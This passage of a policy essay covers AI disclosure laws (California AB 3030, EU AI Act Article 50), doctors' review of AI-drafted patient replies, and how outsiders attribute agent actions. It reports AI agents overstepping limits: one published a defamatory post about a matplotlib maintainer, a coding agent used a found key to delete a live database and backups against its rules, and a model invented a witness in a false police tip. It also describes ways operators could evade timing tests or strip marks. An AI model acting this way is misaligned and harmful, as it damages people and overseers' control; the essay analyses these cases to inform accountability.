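At least 65 percent of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35–45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, and five caught the mistake about the child.

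The gap between those percentages means that, for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited it but left the error in. A log showing that a doctor edited a message is therefore weak evidence that they checked its substance.

If these had been real patients in California, the faulty replies could have gone out without a notice, as long as the doctors' checks counted as review. The missing notice would have correctly indicated that a doctor had approved the reply, but a parent might have taken it to mean that the advice was safe and stayed at home with a child who needed a hospital.

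The study was small, and the patients weren't real. A doctor answering their own patient knows more of the history and has more reason to be careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained a significant error. The researchers suspect that the doctors' attention slipped because most drafts were fine, and better models could make this worse by making errors rarer. Afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

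Trials in working clinics are more reassuring about how often clinicians accept drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies. In three of the trials it covers, clinicians initially used between 12 and 20 percent of the drafts. In one of these, they used only 2.6 percent with little or no editing. In another trial, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, which suggests they were not sending drafts without looking at them.

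Clinicians may also ignore a draft because it is useless, even if they have found no error in it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used drafts over ten months. They used 19.4 percent, but the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that got no response. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, a newer Dartmouth study of 146,000 real messages found that drafts were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that doctors had to catch. None of these figures measures how many errors remained in the messages patients received.

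The New York researchers got their data from audit logs, where health-record software records what staff do. Inspectors could use similar logs to look for AI-written messages that no clinician had opened and that were sent without a notice. That would expose practices that skip the review altogether, but not doctors who open a draft and barely read it.

### How patients react to a disclosure

Medical practices might fear that a notice will upset patients. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded.

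The participants read imaginary exchanges between a patient and a clinician about a prescription refill, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer. The researchers varied whether GPT-3.5 or a doctor had written the reply. They independently varied whether participants were told that AI had written it, told that a human had written it, or told nothing about who wrote it. Some of the disclosures were false, which let the researchers measure the effect of the disclosure separately from the quality of the reply.

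People preferred the AI's replies, rating them 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But an AI disclosure lowered satisfaction regardless of who wrote the reply, by 0.13 points compared with a human disclosure and by 0.09 points compared with none. These differences are small. With an AI disclosure, 78 percent of the ratings were favourable, compared with 82 percent with a human disclosure and 81 percent with none.

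Ratings did not differ significantly between messages with a human disclosure and messages with no disclosure. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise, but they didn't ask participants what they had assumed, and some may not have thought about it. If the suggestion is right, patients in California will take a missing notice to mean that their doctor wrote the message, when the doctor may only have glanced at an AI draft.

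Patients can't reliably correct this impression by reading closely. In one study that Hu and colleagues cover, 392 members of the public correctly identified whether AI or a human had written a reply about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

The Duke experiment didn't include a disclosure that AI had written the message and a doctor had reviewed it. In a follow-up survey, 893 people ranked five ways to disclose AI use. The most popular, which 33 percent ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools," and Duke is adopting it. The sentence is short and friendly, but it exaggerates the doctor's role if AI wrote the whole draft and the doctor only clicked "send".

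The participants were older and better educated than the people who didn't respond, and attitudes may have changed since 2023. Still, such a small drop in satisfaction is a weak reason not to tell patients. A practice could disclose both the AI draft and the doctor's review.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's rules cover far more than health care. Article 50 of its AI Act contains three duties that matter for agents:

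- **Disclosure to people.** A provider, meaning an organisation that develops an AI system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, must make sure that people know when they are interacting with the system, unless this is obvious.
- **Marks for software.** Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect their origin.
- **Visible labels.** A deployer, meaning an organisation or professional that uses an AI system, must label deepfakes and some published text.

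All three apply in December 2026. Article 50 took effect on 2 August, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities handle most enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

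Two other documents explain how to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the whole article, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June, covers the marks and the visible labels but not the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI. Providers of agents have to rely on the guidelines for that duty.

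### When an agent must identify itself

The EU's disclosure duty is broader than AB 3030, which covers one kind of message. It applies to any AI system intended for direct two-way interaction with people. The European Commission's guidelines apply it to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission bases this on the need for transparency about "the delegation of authority and accountability".

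When a provider can't predict whom an agent will encounter, as is often the case, it must design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. For example, an email from an agent could have an AI label at the top. Agents should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. Article 50 requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. Commenting on the May draft, Conventus Law noted that the Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission considered adding agent-related concepts to the law but decided against it. A company could therefore argue in court that the guidelines go further than the Act. The name is still more useful to a bystander than the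 AI disclosure, because a bystander needs to know whom to contact.

If an employee uses AI to help write to a customer, the disclosure duty doesn't apply, because the interaction is between two people. The possibility of a human stepping in doesn't remove the duty. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose the AI's replies unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them. The guidelines don't define "properly" at this point.

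Suppose a doctor's practice had to follow both California's law and the EU's. The notices on its messages would probably differ as follows:

| Message | AB 3030 | EU disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answers a question about a blood test at night, and nobody reads the answer first. | Notice | Disclosure |
| An agent drafts the answer, and a doctor checks it and sends it. | No notice | No disclosure |
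| An agent drafts the answer, and a receptionist checks it and sends it. | Notice | Probably no disclosure |
| An agent writes and sends an appointment reminder, and answers any reply. | No notice | Disclosure |
| A doctor writes the answer without AI. | No notice | No disclosure |

Under either law, a patient can't tell whether the doctor wrote an answer or only checked an AI draft. The notices, like CME's mark, also don't show whether an action was authorised.

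If similar rules had applied in Philadelphia, the false tip would probably have needed a disclosure, because it asked the police to get in touch and a person was likely to read it and reply. The AI Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and the model was using live websites. The disclosure would have named Anthropic, unlike a bare "AI-generated" label, so the police would have had someone to call. But software or the model itself would have had to add the disclosure, and a model that makes up a witness might leave it out.

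### The exemption for reviewed publications

The rule on visible labels covers AI-generated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. A news site's AI-written summary of a town council decision needs a label, but an AI-written fantasy novel doesn't. Private correspondence doesn't count as published.

Deployers can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's guidelines are much more precise about this review than AB 3030 is about a doctor's:

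| | AB 3030 | EU exemption for published text |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A licensed or certified health care provider | People with relevant knowledge and judgement, or a responsible editor |
| What the reviewer must do | "Read and review" the message | Examine the substance, including a check of the facts |
| What is not enough | Not specified | A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval |
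| Changes by AI after the review | Not mentioned | Any substantive change ends the exemption |
| Responsible person or organisation | No requirement to name one | Should be easy for the public to find, with contact details |

The review, like the approval of an agent's action, covers only the version the person saw. If an agent rewrites two paragraphs after the editor's review, the article needs a label again.

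Readers can't see whether a review met the standard. A newspaper that checked every fact and one that checked only the spelling would both publish the article without a label. In the simulation, a doctor who read a draft carefully but missed the error had arguably reviewed its substance, while a doctor who sent it after two seconds had not. The patient would have received the same message from either doctor.

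Regulators can find out more about how publishers review content. Signatories of the code commit to having suitable policies for review before publication and to having someone hold editorial responsibility, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Publishers that haven't signed must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information. A written policy shows what editors are supposed to do, but an investigator would need a record of the review to establish that someone reviewed a particular article.

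A reasonable argument for exempting reviewed text is that readers would soon ignore labels if every text that AI had touched needed one. The guidelines warn of this "banner blindness". The exemption also gives publishers a reason to review what they publish, but unless someone checks, they could pretend to review and benefit just as much. A short line such as "Drafted with AI, checked by the health editor" would keep the incentive, because only reviewed text could truthfully carry it, and readers wouldn't have to guess what a missing label means.

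### Alan Chan's case for labelling actions

Many agent actions, such as liking a post, placing an order or requesting data from a website, produce no text for anyone to read. In *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2025) argued that Article 50 probably requires marks that software can read on these actions too.

The article covers providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" and requires them to mark "the outputs of the AI system". It doesn't define "outputs", so they could be only the synthetic content or everything the system produces. Chan gives three reasons for the broader reading:

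1. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its examples of outputs. A purchase is such a decision, since it takes money from an account and sends goods to a door.
2. The list begins with "such as", so other things can be outputs as well. By the same definition, a system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent infers its actions in this way.
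3. Software often represents an agent's actions as text, which the article explicitly covers.

Chan also appeals to the article's purpose, which includes reducing deception. If thousands of agents like a political post, people may mistake the total for human opinion. If those likes were marked, a platform could filter them out or count them separately. A mark could also include a code for the provider and a pseudonym for the user, so a platform could report abuse to the provider without learning the user's name.

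A web request could be marked simply by adding "AI_generated: True" to its data. Chan wants providers to sign the mark digitally, as buyers sign payment mandates. Signatories to the code of practice similarly mark content with digitally signed metadata, combined with other kinds of marking, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

Eight months after Chan's brief, the European Commission took the opposite view on marking actions. Under its guidelines, an action needs no mark if people are not meant to perceive it directly. The guidelines give the same two examples as Chan, web requests and browser actions. They also exempt source code, very short outputs and messages that only machines process. If an agent's action produces a paragraph or a picture for people to see, the provider must still mark that content.

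The Commission's reading seems more natural, because the article requires outputs to be detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated", which describes a photograph better than a mouse click. Chan's reading also needs a limit. Chan accepts that it would count even the probabilities a model calculates for each next word as outputs, and that marking those would be pointless.

But the Commission's distinction is hard to apply to Chan's example. People can see the total number of likes go up, but not the browser action that added one. Under the guidelines, social media bots must identify themselves when they interact with people, but a like with no conversation may not count as interaction. Such likes could therefore fall outside both duties, although they can mislead people in the way the article is meant to prevent.

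Chan also raises several practical objections to marking actions. Anyone who controls the agent's software can delete the mark from a request without affecting the action. Platforms may not show users the marks they receive. The marks would then mostly identify honest operators, as disclosure lines did in the Linux kernel. Chan replies that recipients could refuse unmarked requests, just as people might decline calls from unverified numbers. That could work for a bank that deals only with known agents, but it would work less well for a public website because ordinary human visitors have no mark either.

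Even a mark that nobody can remove would show only that an AI system acted, as Linear's badge does. Chan expects "AI-generated" to become less informative as AI content spreads, and suggests that people will want to know whose system it was. The guidelines mention that this could be shown with the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store electronic attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations for others to verify. A dental supplier could use an attestation to check that the practice had authorised its agent to order supplies, but would still not know whether anyone at the practice had seen the order for 4,000 toothbrushes.

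## Judging from outside whether an agent acted alone

Most agent actions on the open internet carry no label or signature that outsiders can rely on. Outsiders have to work out who decided on an action from the text, the timing and whatever the operator chooses to disclose. In February 2026, a software developer tried to do this after an AI agent published an attack on him.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

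Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, the charting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program that deleted Summer Yue's emails.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The project had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

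The agent then published a 1,100-word post on its own blog attacking Shambaugh for the decision. It later posted an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's blog rather than his account.

Shambaugh had nobody to complain to, because the agent's operator was unknown. That same week, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up. In that case readers knew whom to blame. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised.

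### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh charted the agent's activity on GitHub using a method a reader had sent him. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. The rejected code, the attack and the apology all fell within that period, and the attack appeared eight hours into it.

One person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so software was almost certainly running the account. But an operator can type "write a post about him" in a few seconds, and the chart would look the same. Shambaugh therefore calls the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but says it is still unclear whether the operator directed the attack. He also looked at the time of day, which might have revealed when the operator slept, but much of the activity was replies to other people and probably reflected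 when American users were awake.

According to Shambaugh, the agent's posts also had many features typical of AI text, such as em dashes, bold type and short lead-in questions. The agent had researched and written posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have, and with obvious factual errors. This evidence concerns only who wrote the attack, and a person could still have ordered it.

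### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own reminders and blog frequently about its work. Their messages to it were mostly five to ten words long. When it reported that someone had mentioned it on GitHub, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and said that when criticism followed, they told the agent only "you should act more professional".

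They also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its rules prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly because it was so ordinary. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

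If all of this is true, the operator neither directed nor approved the attack, but it is unclear whether they had permitted it in advance. They had told the agent to blog and to answer critics as it liked, and the file encouraged it to push back. But the same file banned being "an asshole", which seems to clearly cover publicly attacking a volunteer for following his project's rules. As with the false tip in Philadelphia, the answer depends on how one reads a vague instruction.

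### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh set out three explanations and estimated how likely each one was:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering, reading or approving it. | 75% | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll. The operator's account and the agent's own comments agree that guidance came only afterwards. |
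| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it. | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and left the agent running for six days. |
| A person wrote the attack, or prompted a chatbot for it, and pretended to be an agent. | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before, and people had posed as agents elsewhere. |

Under the first explanation, the operator may have written a combative personality file and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have made the file more combative itself, since OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to update it. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "1st ammendment", while others read like AI text, so Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably between these two possibilities.

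Not all of the evidence helps to separate the first explanation from the second. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence E changes the odds between them as follows:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | autonomous) / P(E | directed)

The em dashes and the speed of the writing are about equally likely under both explanations, because the agent wrote the text in either case. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and the odds barely change. This evidence counts only against a human author, and the 59 hours of activity also count mainly against a human author. So the ratio of 75 to 20 must rest largely on guesses about the operator's motives and on the operator's own account.

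### Why the statement did not settle the matter

The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and because they stayed anonymous, they would have risked little by lying. One line of the denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator presumably left out a "not", but nobody can check.

The operator published their account on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent but also shows that they could upload posts there themselves. The agent published its own copy of SOUL.md, which matches the operator's apart from a few missing lines at the end. The match only weakly supports the operator's account, since one person controlled both sources and could have written the file after the event.

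The agent's comments are no more reliable as evidence. In one, it said that after the attack, its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. But it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh thinks the comment is too confused to deserve much weight.

He had asked whoever owned the agent for the history of its SOUL.md file, and for a unique code posted from one of the agent's accounts to prove ownership. An edit history could have shown whether "Don't stand down" was there before the attack. The operator published only one version of the file and no logs of their conversations with the agent, so the only other evidence outsiders had was its public activity on GitHub. They still can't determine whether the agent acted alone, though one explanation is more likely than the others.

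Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted alone matters little to the rest of us, because either way an agent can now easily produce personal attacks that are hard to trace. The harm to him is the same in both cases, but the remedy is different. If the operator ordered the attack, someone needs to stop that person, whereas if a careless personality file was enough to cause it, many well-meaning operators need to change how they set up their agents.

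### Moltbook and the four-hour cycle

Outsiders faced the same problem on a much larger scale with Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum exclusively for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there were discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and promoting a crab-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

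The platform's promise that only agents could post was unreliable. The security company Wiz found that the database was open to anyone and about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could use this access to post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to infer from the timing of posts which agents were acting without human prompting.

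The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat". An agent on Moltbook wakes on a timer, typically every four hours or more, reads the forum, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. If nobody interferes, its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. A person can prompt it at any moment, which would make the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

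The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between an agent's posts measures how irregularly it posts. A CoV below 0.5 counts as autonomous, one above 1.0 as human-influenced, and anything in between as ambiguous. Comments don't count, because agents can reply to a mention at any time. An agent needs at least five posts, which give four intervals.

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, and another at intervals of 0.2, 9, 1 and 5.8 hours. Both average exactly four hours, so a simple count of posts would not distinguish them. The calculation goes like this:

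| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean interval | 4.0 h | 4.0 h |
| Differences from the mean | 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0 | −3.8, 5, −3, 1.8 |
| Mean of the squared differences | 0.005 | 12.92 |
| Standard deviation (the square root) | 0.07 h | 3.59 h |
| CoV | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The first agent is clearly autonomous by this measure. The second looks erratic but falls into the ambiguous group. However, statisticians often divide the sum of the squared differences by one less than the number of intervals, here three instead of four. That would give the second agent a score of 1.04 and put it in the human-influenced group. Li doesn't specify which version the study used, and the choice matters most for agents with few posts.

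### What Li found

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted at least five times. Of these, 15.3 percent were autonomous by the timing measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent were ambiguous.

Li then traced each of six themes that had made headlines to the first agent that posted about it. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Crustafarianism, claims of consciousness and cryptocurrency promotion all started with agents that posted irregularly. The first manifesto against humanity came from an agent in the ambiguous group, with a CoV of 0.88. Li attributes that theme to people anyway, because its share of posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent after a shutdown that forced operators to reconnect their agents. A fifth theme, agents' talk of "my human", came from suggestions in Moltbook's instructions to agents.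 The evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed.

Shambaugh misreads the study as estimating that 54 percent of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. The figure is the share of classifiable agents with irregular timing, not the share of activity, and it includes agents that wrote their own posts after a nudge from their owners.

### Problems with the timing test

The heartbeat controls when an agent wakes, but the agent then decides whether to post. If it posts at each waking with probability p, regardless of what it did before, its CoV over a long period will be close to √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wakings would have a CoV of about 0.71 and count as ambiguous, even if no human had intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wakings. The 15.3 percent could therefore leave out many agents that acted alone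 but often chose not to post.

Some of the agents that passed the test don't seem to have followed the usual cycle either. The autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day. Agents that posted more often than that must have run on a faster timer or posted more than once per waking. A plain script that posts every two hours would also pass the test.

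Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so the main check was the shutdown. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security breach and came back on 3 February. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular agents and reconnected them quickly.

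The shutdown itself could be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. An agent that posted both before and after it has one very long interval. Ten intervals of four hours and one of 44 hours give a CoV of 1.5, so even an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would look human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If the gap stayed in, the early returners may look irregular mainly because they had been on Moltbook before it closed.

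The paper also contradicts itself about which agents came back first. In one passage the human-influenced agents return first, and in another the heartbeat-driven agents resume "before human operators re-engaged". The passages cover different periods, so both sets of numbers could be correct even though the explanations conflict. Li wrote the paper within three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

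Timing is much better evidence of coordination between accounts. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of all the comments in the first part of the study, almost all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single person was running all four with a script, though their comments were more varied than one would expect from a single author. Li therefore treats machine-like timing as a sign of human control here, but as a sign of autonomy in the rest of the study. Both conclusions could be right, because regular timing shows that software sent the posts but not who decided what they would say.

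The study is still a good reason not to treat Moltbook's famous posts as spontaneous, though Li's percentages are much less certain than that conclusion. People could easily post through the agents, so anyone who claims that an agent invented a religion unprompted needs to provide evidence.

### The agent attribution problem

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) also studied Moltbook, using 370,737 posts from its first 12 days, and were more pessimistic. The "agent attribution problem" is their term for the difficulty of telling whether an agent acted on its own reasoning or carried out private instructions. They think better tools won't remove the problem, because it arises wherever people can configure agents in secret.

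In one formal model, each post p has a hidden value z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a person directed it. An observer sees only X, the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. The conjecture is that X never determines z for a single post.

For any post that an agent produced autonomously, a person could have privately told an agent to write about that topic, in that style, at around that time, and the result could have been identical. Since the observer can't see the instructions, everything the observer knows is consistent with both an autonomous post and a directed one. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to an exact text with a time and place, but Zerhoudi and colleagues consider only these two extremes. An observer who can't tell even those apart can't make finer distinctions either.

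The attack on Shambaugh fits this argument. He himself suggested that someone might have started the three-day session with instructions to retaliate against anyone who got in the agent's way. Those instructions would have produced the same post, with the same timing and em dashes.

The conjecture assumes that the operator gave the instructions before the period the observer is studying, and that the agent's configuration stays hidden. A platform that published its agents' instructions could therefore solve part of the problem, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge.

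They also make an exception for very fast reactions. If an agent posts about an unexpected event before a person would have had time to write and send an instruction, the post is more likely to be autonomous. For example, an agent that comments on an earthquake four seconds after the first report probably acted alone. A slow reaction doesn't prove whether a person was involved.

A fast reaction shows that nobody dictated or approved the post after the event, but a person could still have written a standing order weeks earlier, such as "whenever there is an earthquake, blame the government". In the terms used here, a post made under such an order was probably permitted in advance, or directed if the order fixed the wording.

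The argument shows only that both explanations are possible for every post, not that they are equally likely. A person could have told an agent to post a dull remark about file formats at four in the morning, but few people would. Shambaugh's 75 percent is compatible with the conjecture as long as readers treat the figure as an estimate, not a finding.

Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked agents by outward signs such as reputation, a verified email address and a proven link to an owner, then compared the top 40 percent with the bottom 40 percent. The top group averaged 2.71 upvotes per post and the bottom group 1.73. Agents in the top group were also much less likely to post only once. The ranking could help someone choose which agents' posts to use as data, but it does not measure autonomy, because the researchers never knew which agents people were directing.

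### Where the two papers conflict

Li writes that the attribution problem is "not inherently intractable" and needs the right analytical tools, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that it is "not a detection problem awaiting better tools". These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Li classifies agents by their whole posting history, while Zerhoudi and colleagues' conjecture concerns single posts. An agent's habits across many posts can be informative even if no single post is.

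They do conflict when Li draws conclusions about particular posts, and here Zerhoudi and colleagues have the better argument. Li states, for example, that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness". Li's evidence is that the agent's posts were irregular overall, but even if its owner prompted it often, the agent could have written this post unprompted.

They also disagree about what "autonomous" means. An owner might write "argue that humans are obsolete" in an agent's personality file, then leave it alone for two weeks while it posts on that theme every four hours. By Li's test, the agent is autonomous because nobody disturbed its posting rhythm. For Zerhoudi and colleagues, a person directed the posts through a private instruction. This dispute doesn't arise under the five states, because the posts were permitted in advance under a rule the owner wrote.

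An operator who knows about the timing test can also defeat it. Li accepts that someone could schedule their prompts at regular intervals, but expects the effort to deter people. The effort is small, since a person can write ten posts in an evening and have the agent publish one every four hours. The test works best on people who aren't trying to hide their involvement, who are also the most likely to answer truthfully if asked.

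### "The agent did it" as an excuse

If outsiders can't tell whether the agent or its operator decided on an action, the operator can blame the agent for something the operator ordered. A signal that marks actions as autonomous might even make this excuse look official.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, rejected the excuse that an agent acted on its own at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his remarks word for word. Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools", including the idea that agents "break loose" and "have wills and desires of their own". He said that in many cases where companies had announced that an agent escaped their control, the audit trails would show that "they were instructed to go do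 things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

The FTC has since begun to investigate. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official confirmed that the inquiry covers the industry and concerns dangers to consumers, but the article reports no findings yet. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson's position is not law, because no statute, rule or court decision supports it.

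In 2024, Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought the maker of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. On this view, the person who directs an agent to do harm is responsible, but the company that built the model may not be. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025.

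Ferguson is right that an agent can't bear responsibility, but his account of what happened doesn't fit every case. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small car rental software company, ran into a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. This took about nine seconds. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules, according to Brinsa, and the agent broke them. An audit trail that showed the agent only following instructions would be false here, as it would be for Yue's inbox.

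The company was still responsible for much of what happened. It had left a key that could delete live data where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform did not require a second confirmation. Someone can truthfully report that an action was unauthorised and still be responsible for making it possible. Calling the action unauthorised excuses them only if people assume that whoever didn't order an action bears no blame for it.

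Whether an agent's action was directed or unauthorised could decide a hacking case. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects consumer protection law to reach companies whatever their agents did, but doubts that hacking law does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on hacking, covers a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, so a prosecutor may have to prove that someone meant the agent to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to harm done by agents.

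Operators can have different reasons to lie about whether an agent acted alone. An operator who faces a lawsuit gains by calling an action autonomous, and so does one who wants attention for a seemingly independent machine. Shambaugh lists publicity among the possible motives of Rathbun's operator, and many owners of agents on Moltbook apparently enjoyed the spectacle. In either case, an operator's unsupported claim that the agent acted alone is weak evidence.

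Rathbun's operator began a conditional apology with "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. By their own account, they set up an agent that could publish anything, told it not to ask them before responding, and only suggested that it be more professional after it had attacked someone. Those admissions are enough to hold them responsible for carelessness, even if nobody ever learns whether they also ordered the post.

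## How a signal could be specified and audited

Only MJ Rathbun's operator had the agent's logs, so other people had little way to check the operator's account of the attack on Shambaugh. An authority signal is more useful if it is backed by a stored record that somebody other than the operator can check. Existing systems do parts of this for very different audiences.

### Eight cases compared

| Case | Who sees the signal | What it tells apart | Who or what sets it | Evidence behind it | Who checks it |
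|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit mode displays | Pilots | Modes, but not what caused a change | The autoflight software | The system's own state | Regulators, when they approve the design |
| Automated cars | Drivers, people on the street, investigators | Whether a person or the automation is in control | The car's software | A log of changes of control | Investigators, after a crash |
| Exchange order marks | Exchanges and regulators | Manual or automated (CME); who chose the investment and who executed it (EU) | Usually the sender | Stored messages and firms' own records | Exchanges, clearing members and regulators |
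| Approval prompts | The user | Approved or refused | The agent or separate software | A click, occasionally a digital signature | Usually nobody |
| Code repositories and task boards | Co-workers | Whether an agent acted, and sometimes who accepted the result | The platform or the contributor | Session logs and the change history | Reviewers |
| Payment mandates | Shops, wallets and sometimes banks | Approved or permitted in advance | Software that holds the buyer's or the agent's key | Signed mandates | The shop and the wallet, before payment |
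| Label laws | Patients and readers | Unreviewed AI text or everything else | Whoever sends or publishes the text | Unspecified in California; a review process in the EU | Medical boards and national authorities |
| Disputed agent posts | Anyone online | None of the five states | The operator, if anyone | Public activity and the operator's account | Anyone, but without the logs |

None of these signals separates all five states. Payment mandates come closest, because a shop can tell an approved purchase from one that the buyer permitted in advance. No signal has a value for unauthorised actions, probably because software that recognised such an action would normally block it. People usually discover afterwards that an action was unauthorised, so a specification has to let someone change the state later.

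The more reliable signals come from software involved in the event. A shop can check which key signed the mandate, and a car's computer can record whether it is steering. CME's mark and the Linux kernel's disclosure line are weaker because they often depend on a person entering a value that may be against their interests.

Shops, exchanges and crash investigators receive records they can check, while patients and pedestrians get a notice, a lamp or nothing. A specification could narrow this gap by requiring a short label for bystanders, with a reference number that leads to a full record.

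### What incident reports leave out

Public reports of AI failures rarely contain the information such a record would hold. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap, and places 224 of them under "unclear provenance".

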